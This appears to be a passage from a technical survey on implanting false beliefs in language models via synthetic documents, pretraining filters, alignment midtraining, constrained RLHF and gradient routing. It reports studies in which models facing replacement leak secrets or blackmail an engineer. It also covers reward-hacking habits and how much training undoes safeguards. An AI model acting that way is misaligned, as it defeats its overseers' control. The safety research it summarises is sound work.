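| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
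|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | 5 | The US announced tariffs in April 2025 and abandoned them days later |
| Event before the training data end | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Absurd | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |

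### Prompts and weight edits

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had another language model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective one. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so it has to be included in every new conversation.

For weight editing they used AlphaEdit, which treats part of one layer as a lookup table. A weight matrix W turns a key k, a list of numbers representing the subject, into a value v, which represents what the model associates with that subject. The edit adds a correction Δ such that

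(W + Δ)k = v′ and Δk₀ = 0,

where v′ is the new value and k₀ stands for the keys of facts that should stay the same. Suppose W has a single row, (2, 1). It turns the key (1, 1) into 3 and the protected key (1, 0) into 2. Adding (0, 2) to the row raises the first value to 5 and leaves the second at 2.

This method suits edits that replace one object with another, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, but expert knowledge rarely comes in that form. Slocum and colleagues split each longer account into single sentences and made an edit for each one. A sentence like "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent" was too short for the model to connect with the rest of the account. In longer sentences, the key represented the surrounding words as well as the subject. Making many differently worded edits for each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

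### Writing the documents

Synthetic document finetuning, as Slocum and colleagues carried it out, has five steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as research papers, news articles and textbooks, then propose and write specific documents of each type.
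3. Have a language model criticise and revise the documents.
4. Put the same short tag in front of every document, and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. Train the model to predict all this text, as in its original training, but leave the tag itself out of the loss.

The description matters because a claim can have consequences for topics far from its own. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies would divide the force by eight instead of four. A planet on a circular orbit would spiral into the sun or away from it after the slightest disturbance. Documents written without a shared description might disagree on whether the Earth's year stays the same.

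Including the tag and the web texts trains the model to bring up the claim mainly after the tag, which ordinary users never type. Without them, a model trained on a false account of a drug's approval may mention the drug when someone asks about careers in health policy. The documents averaged about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and generating a full set cost about $80 per claim with the model that Slocum and colleagues used for most experiments.

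### Using and defending a claim

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. This includes whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it indirectly. To test a false claim about cakes, they asked the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out at their working temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and they discarded unclear answers.

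Prompts and documents both led the model to use most of the claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were absurd. Editing the model's weights mostly failed. The results for events after the training data are less informative, because even the unmodified Llama often favoured the false version. The real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were more surprising than the invented ones.

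The methods differed more when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In their example, the prompted and edited models correctly answered that the Kansas amendment had failed (59 per cent of voters opposed it), while the model trained on documents repeated the false claim that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. In four-turn debates against another language model, prompted models often gave up the claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it and often argued back.

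Extra reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer it wrote that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. The result may not apply to newer models, because they reason for much longer and the models tested had probably had little training in questioning what they had learned.

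Contrary evidence had a much larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned accurate information, models trained on documents abandoned many of their implanted claims. False information from the search misled the original model about as much, so the effect comes more from models' tendency to accept search results than from a weakness specific to implanted claims. An expert can't rely on training documents alone if the model will see search results that contradict them.

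A model can apply a claim it learned from documents but reject the claim when asked to find an error. After training on documents that described gravity as following an inverse-cube law, a model used the law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as the error.

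### Likeness to genuine knowledge

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test what information it contains. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false general statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. Whether a claim was implanted through prompts or documents, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was absurd. Since prompted claims also passed this test, passing it doesn't mean that a claim will survive a challenge.

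In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about 20 false and 20 true claims. They then trained a probe on these claims and on 20 subjects they had not implanted, leaving out one subject at a time to test it. The probe detected none of the false claims about events after the training data and missed three of the five about earlier events. It did detect the subtle technical errors and the absurd claims.

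A detectable difference does not prove that the model treats a claim as false. Slocum and colleagues examined a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features concerned false statements or hypothetical situations, but others responded to how normal or conventional something was. The generated documents contained words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

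The behavioural tests are similarly ambiguous. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that pretends to. Slocum and colleagues tried to separate the two by telling the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions, but not when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. It also dropped plausible claims more often than a model trained on documents did when a wrong answer would have caused harm. According to the essay, harmful claims are a slightly better test, but models sometimes role-play those as well.

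### When expert knowledge contradicts the model

Before training the model on any documents, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well the model would adopt a claim after training, with r² near 0.6 on most tests. The model's ratings of a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a much weaker predictor.

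An expert can make the same measurement before paying for documents. A new dosage limit published after the model's training data ended should be easy to teach, because little in the model contradicts it. A finding that overturns a long-established treatment is harder to teach, because the model has learned the old view from many sources. After training, the model may use the new finding in a treatment plan but reject it when a doctor asks for a critical review. True claims should have fewer contradictions in the wider literature than the false ones used in the experiments, but training still depends on what the model has already learned, whether or not the new claim is true.

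Models usually began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and belief in absurd claims kept growing up to 40,000. One absurd claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, reduced belief in this claim from 80 to 50 per cent. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using more different ones.

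### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues tested what makes documents effective by taking poor ones, full of contradictions, vague statements and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and having a language model repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the description and stating its content more directly helped substantially, much more than making them look realistic.

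Variety among the documents had little effect on how well models answered direct questions, but a large effect on how well they did indirect tasks. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. A model trained only on paraphrases of the original description could answer questions about the cake claim, for example, but was less likely to apply it to an oven or a maintenance budget. An expert should therefore put the claim in documents about many kinds of work, and spend less effort on making each document convincing.

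The apparent authority of the source made almost no difference to belief. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, left belief about the same, although replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered it on some tests. Even a notice at the top of every document, warning that someone had inserted it to make a language model believe something false, reduced belief only in the absurd claims. The model could recognise the warning when asked about it, but training still implanted the plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues found only one change that prevented this for every kind of claim, which was to put the material into conversations where the model had instructions to pretend that the claim was true.

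The same insensitivity could be a problem for an expert who trains a model on a mixed collection of papers, because the model may learn a plausible but mistaken result even when the paper has a label such as "retracted".

### Teaching a model to absorb its prompt

Slocum and colleagues concluded that prompting leaves a model's underlying beliefs unchanged. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are less certain. In the examples in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, prompts sometimes appeared to change what a model believed, so a statement that looked like a lie might have been an honest answer.

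Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, showed that training can make a model much more likely to answer as if a claim in its prompt were true. They trained one model on documents about many different claims, placing each claim in a marked field of the prompt before the document about it. An engineer can then put a new claim in the field without retraining the model. They counted an answer as a success only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training claims and 86 per cent with 10,000.

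When asked for consequences or rough estimates, this model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about one claim, except on events after the training data. It cited the prompt more often in practical tasks and gave in more easily when a user pushed back. The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the claims about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of the time without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger count citations as failures because they want realistic situations for safety tests, but an expert would often prefer an answer that names its source.

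Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model internally treated the claims as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. The signal was strong when the original model processed a false claim, but after training, false claims in the field produced a signal like that of true ones. They then rewarded the model for following claims without citing the prompt, which raised its scores further. They caution that this reward may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

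In the same comparison, models trained on documents about a single claim became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional or invented ones, while the model trained on many claims kept most of this ability. Scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for either kind of model, so an engineer who checked only those scores would not notice this decline.

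### From recall to use

Implanted claims do not always carry over to related tasks. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mainly with the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The models could often recall a claim when asked but did not act on it during a task. Training on documents can also fail to shape a model's conduct. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presenting the exploitation of flawed tests as compatible with good behaviour did not stop that habit from leading to wider misbehaviour.

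Højmark and Scheurer made claims more prominent by dropping two of the original precautions, the tag and, in some experiments, the web texts. They also wrote documents closer to the intended task. For example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect a model rewriting a web service, but a document about error handling in such services would affect it. With a fixed training budget, training three times on a smaller set of documents often changed behaviour more than training once on a larger set.

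They recommend reading roughly five documents and correcting the description before generating thousands. They once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their data, and fixed the repetition by supplying random names and a list of things to avoid.

Training a finished assistant on plain documents can also damage it. After such training, gpt-oss-120b failed to stop at the end of 2 to 10 per cent of its answers and trailed off into gibberish, and some models scored lower on general tests. A commenter on the post reported avoiding the loss of ability by training on the documents before the model learned to act as an assistant. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) pursues a related idea, teaching the claim to an earlier version of the model and transferring what it learned to the finished assistant.

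## Imposing safety constraints on language models

Nobody can write the rule "do not help build a weapon" as an equation. Enforcing it by projection would require an exact test for whether a paragraph could help someone build a weapon, and no such test exists. Developers therefore approximate the rule by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, adding text about how an AI system should behave, penalising harmful answers in the loss, or confining dangerous knowledge to parameters that they later delete.

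### Filtering documents

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in, they used fairly harmless facts from the same fields, which a public set of multiple-choice questions covers. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a filter with two stages:

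1. A blocklist contains technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks. About 92 per cent passed in this way.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to be dangerous. The filter removes those above a chosen threshold.

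The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. In the strictest version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage with higher-quality text. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 5.0 per cent.

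Much of what such a filter removes is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter catches 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in abilities unrelated to biology, though they acknowledge that standard tests could miss other effects of removing so much text.

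Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. To measure the remaining knowledge more accurately, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on chosen topics.

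Filtering had a much clearer advantage when training continued. The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps, and circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when models were trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for someone with the computers and the skill. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

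Filtering the training data cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer before each question, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. This can be useful if the model runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer could give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. But if the model's weights are public, the developer cannot control what people put in the prompt.

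O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. A language model had produced them by rewriting real documents one at a time, without a shared account of the false facts. This is a plausible reason for the failure, because Slocum and colleagues found that consistency matters in synthetic document finetuning.

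### Finer filters and broader skills

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents can preserve more useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless example of knowledge to remove. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents, but did less damage to other abilities. The effect was greater in larger models, and the largest needed 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of medical performance as they would have without filtering. The models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical questions, so a model doesn't need to know a subject well to handle requests about it properly.

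Hacking is harder to remove, perhaps because it relies on general programming skill. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the tasks the model practised on in reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, so general progress added more hacking ability than the filter removed.

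Filtering also seems to work poorly against undesirable behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text sometimes made models less robust after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a harmful request. Adding text may work better than removing it for changing such behaviour.

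### Text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or harm people. A language model acting as an AI assistant might imitate these systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different selections of text. For two of the models, about 1 per cent of the text was generated documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems facing a temptation. The systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

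The test described 4,174 situations and offered a good and a bad action in each. In a typical situation, the model had to decide whether to design its successor to serve the developers' goals or its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The documents covered situations similar to those in the first group of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
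|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The difference remained after further training on conversations and human preferences. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 points.

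Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and they tested which of two options a small model selects, not what a capable model does over a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents on a more capable model, similar to o4-mini. OpenAI added them during midtraining, which comes after the main part of pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. It trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

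On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both models trained on them did at least as well as the model trained without them. On agentic tasks, all three models had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, which could make good conduct easier to learn later. These results count against the simple account that a model copies whatever behaviour it reads about. They are weaker evidence about documents that explain why an AI system should behave in a certain way, because OpenAI did not test any.

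### Documents that explain principles

Several developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic a constitution. Developers usually teach it by training the model on example conversations, but different principles can fit the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained why the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.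 The documents acted as an inductive bias, because they determined which of two explanations the model learned from conversations that fitted both.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to safety. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking secrets. Their documents discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify bad means. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

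| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. But Qwen3-32B also approached zero without the documents when there were many more conversations that included reasoning, so on that model the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

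Explaining the rules also changed how models applied them. After training on a spec that listed five rules without explaining them, Qwen2.5-32B misinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules reduced this to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12 per cent.

Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate of harmful actions across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

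Another set of examples consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the results as much as 85 million tokens of examples that more closely resembled the tests. Before training on the conversations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When they left out this step, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

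Kutasov and colleagues also used documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI characters who behave admirably. These reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used methods of this kind for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. They caution that their tests cover a limited number of situations, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

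### How easily other data override the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training matches the documents less closely. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

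Baines and colleagues repeated the training after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, which makes the result less surprising, but the 164 still outweighed everything the model had read about the charter. In conversation, the model discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed the change.

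The model also applied rules inconsistently when it was trained on documents about them but not on examples of following them. When the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the model followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained without the documents. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but did not demonstrate them. In a different model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned from examples, but by only 8 points when it was trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

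These tests used an artificial task, mostly with one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic followed its documents with training that was consistent with them. A developer can't assume that explaining a principle to a model will protect that principle from even a few contradictory examples.

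### Separate scores for help and harm

Most safety training rewards a model for its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers. A single score has to combine helpfulness with safety, and according to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), models trained this way may put too much weight on helpfulness.

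*Safe RLHF* (2023) trained two scoring models instead. The reward model R learned from comparisons of helpfulness. The cost model C learned from comparisons of harm and from labels that marked each answer as safe or unsafe. To give the costs a meaningful zero, the method imagines an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above the border and the cost of safe ones below it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the goal as

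maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is a request, y the model's answer and τ the limit on the average cost. KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from the original model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Lagrange multipliers can adjust the price of harm during training so that the average stays within the limit.

An average can hide rare but serious harm. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero on average cost. HC-RLHF, from 2025, replaces this limit with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs. Other methods change the training. SafeDPO solves a similar problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves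 the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model. When people compare two harmless answers, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost. Both costs can still stay below zero, which counts as safe, but the paper shows two harmless answers that the older type of cost model rated unsafe, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70. The paper's new cost model, trained on answers that people had labelled individually, rated both safe, with scores of 0.05 and 0.35. Two examples are too few to show how common such mistakes are. The paper also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

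All these methods limit the cost that a network assigns to an answer, rather than the harm the answer does. If the cost model assigns a low cost to a harmful answer, training does not penalise the language model for that answer, however strictly it enforces the limit.

Rewards can still improve behaviour beyond the situations used in training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at OpenAI for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models scored better on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when people pressed the models to behave badly.

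### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents, since the model still learns from any that are missed. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to reduce the harm from such mistakes. The developer trains the network so that dangerous knowledge collects in a reserved part, then deletes that part after training.

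Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, treats documents in three ways:

- **Documents that are clearly dangerous** change only the reserved parameters. The computer calculates the slope of the loss for every parameter, then sets the slopes for all the others to zero.
- **Documents that are clearly harmless** pass through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
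- **Documents with an uncertain label** train the whole network in the usual way.

A model with two parameters shows why selective gradient masking still works when some labels are missing. Let r be an ordinary parameter and d a reserved one, both starting at zero, and suppose the model has fully learned a dangerous fact when r + d = 1. If one fifth of the documents about the fact have no label, every document raises d, but only the unlabelled ones raise r. So r grows a fifth as fast as d, and learning stops at r = 0.17 and d = 0.83. Deleting d leaves 17 per cent of what the model learned. A filter would remove the labelled documents, but with enough training, the model would still learn the whole fact from the remaining fifth. With selective gradient masking, the unlabelled documents have less effect because d already accounts for most of what they contain. Cloud and colleagues call this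 absorption.

Shilov and colleagues tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They used a network with 64 million parameters and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer for Spanish. At every rate of missing labels they tried, the masked network retained less Spanish than a network trained on filtered data. With filtering, the network learned much of the language from even a few missed Spanish stories. But masking also left the network somewhat worse at English.

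They then removed knowledge of biology from a network with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from a real, imperfect classifier. At any level of performance on other subjects, masking removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, even when the filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The network needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level on general subjects.

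*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) gives each dangerous subject its own small module. The method, GRAM, lets a developer switch modules on for some users and off for others, so one training run replaces a separate model trained on filtered data for each combination. A network with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM kept or removed knowledge of these subjects about as well as filtering did, and its results stayed close to filtering in networks from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When only part of the dangerous text was labelled, GRAM removed far more of the dangerous knowledge than filtering did.

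Rathi and Radford found that filtering can also tolerate noisy labels if pretraining uses enough computation. The benefit of masking for a very large model with realistic labels is therefore uncertain. However, Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked into the ordinary parameters as their networks grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to behaviour learned during reinforcement learning. The method adds small removable components to a trained model and keeps its original weights fixed. The monitors that label the unwanted behaviour systematically miss certain kinds of cases, which is more realistic than random errors. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion for learning from examples.

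### What further training restores

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, which can undo its safety constraints. Methods of imposing these constraints differ in how much data it takes to undo them. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training their Wikipedia networks on biology until the networks predicted it as well as an ordinary network did. For comparison, they included RMU, an unlearning method that changes a finished model's internal representations of a subject. The figures for documents about conduct come from Baines and colleagues, and those for safety fine-tuning from O'Brien and colleagues.

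| Method | State of the knowledge | Further training that undid the method |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology articles only | Mostly never learned | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | Mostly never learned | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | Learned, then mostly deleted | 92 million tokens |
| RMU | Suppressed but recoverable | 13 million tokens |
| Documents about conduct | Present, with some uses discouraged | 164 contrary examples |
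| Safety fine-tuning | Present, with some uses discouraged | Often a few dozen steps |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others because they concern a model's choices rather than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted more than three times as many tokens as Shilov and colleagues', but they were much larger and faced a different test. Both studies still support the conclusion that knowledge takes far longer to restore if the model never acquired it, or if developers deleted it along with the parameters that held it, than if later training only suppressed it.

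Screening the training data does not guarantee how a model will behave. A model without dangerous biological knowledge can still follow instructions in its prompt, and blackmail requires only the ability to read and write email. Developers have to rely on documents and rewards to teach rules about conduct, and these can discourage an action but leave the model able to take it. Filtering and masking are most useful for open-weight models, because the developer can't control later training, and for narrow, specialised knowledge, because the developer can identify much of the relevant text in advance.

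## Testing whether a network contains a known law or algorithm

Engineers can test whether a trained network contains a piece of knowledge, whether it uses that knowledge to produce its answers, and whether it applies the knowledge to new tasks. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

In the two-parameter curve example, training on mirrored data gave f(x) = 0x + 0.965x², which we can treat as a tiny network with two hidden units, x and x². A probe trained on these units can always recover the input's sign, because the first unit is the input itself, so the network contains the sign. To test whether the network uses it, we can run the network on 2, replace the first unit's value with −2 and let the computation continue. This intervention leaves the output at 3.86, so the network doesn't use the sign, as the mirror rule requires. In the plain fit, with weights of 0.5 and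 0.7, the same replacement changes the output from 3.8 to 1.8.

But the network doesn't keep the mirror rule when it is trained on a new task. Suppose we train it further on a different symmetric curve, with a single measurement of 2 at x = 1. Both hidden units equal 1 at this point, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount, to 0.518 and 1.483. The network now predicts 2 at x = 1 but 0.965 at x = −1. A network built without the term ax would predict 2 at both points.

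Probes were the first of these tests to become common. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers catalogued many kinds of information that probes can read from networks between 2016 and 2019. It warns that finding information in a network supports only limited conclusions. The experiments on implanted facts support this warning.

### Measuring a learned symmetry

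We can test a network for a symmetry without examining its internals, by transforming the input and checking whether the output changes as it should. Kreiman and colleagues did this with their transformer for molecules, which had no physics built in. When they rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it to a cosine similarity above 0.99. They also tested a version that received each atom's place in the input list, so its architecture no longer treated the atoms as an unordered set. Shuffling the list changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, less than 5 per cent of the model's usual error.

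A network can apparently learn this symmetry, at least approximately, from a tiny fraction of the possible orders. This result qualifies the argument, based on estimates by Bigi and colleagues, that learning it from data is impractical. Kreiman and colleagues do not suggest leaving the symmetry out of real models, since it is easy to build in.

Tests on the output don't show what happens to a symmetry inside the network. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, developed a score for the equivariance of a single layer:

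1. Run the network on a set of images and on slightly rotated, shifted and resized copies, and record the layer's activity both times.
2. Treat each position in the layer's grid as a variable, and keep the main patterns, which account for 99 per cent of the variation.
3. Find a weighted combination of positions in the first recording and another in the second whose values correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next-best pair, and so on.
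4. Average the correlations.

A score of 1 means a linear formula can recover the spatial patterns in one recording from the other, and a score of 0 means the two are unrelated. If a shift only moves the layer's response from the left half to the right, every combination of positions on the left has an exact match on the right, and the score is 1. When Lin and colleagues applied known shifts, rotations and changes of scale directly to a layer's activity, the score stayed above 0.85. For random activity, it was close to 0.

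In ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs, the score in the deeper layers was about 0.45 without data augmentation and 0.62 with it. A second score, for invariance, also requires the two combinations in each pair to have similar weights. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised this score from about 0.28 to 0.41.

A score of 0.62 is an average correlation, not the percentage of cases in which the layer obeys the symmetry. It counts any linear relation between the recordings, whereas equivariance requires a particular one. The transformations were small, with rotations of at most 15 degrees, and training and testing used the same kinds. The result is good evidence that augmentation changes a network's internal layers as well as its outputs, but it doesn't show how the network would handle an upside-down photograph.

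The choice of measure can also affect which architecture looks better. Wilson's comparison favoured vision transformers, but on Lin and colleagues' measure, a vision transformer scored 0.47 in its last layer, slightly below the 0.51 of a large convolutional network.

### A distance law in the attention weights

A physical law is harder to find than a symmetry, because it could take many forms inside a network. Kreiman and colleagues looked for one in their transformer's attention weights. In each layer, every atom i gives every atom j a weight,

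a_ij = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ),

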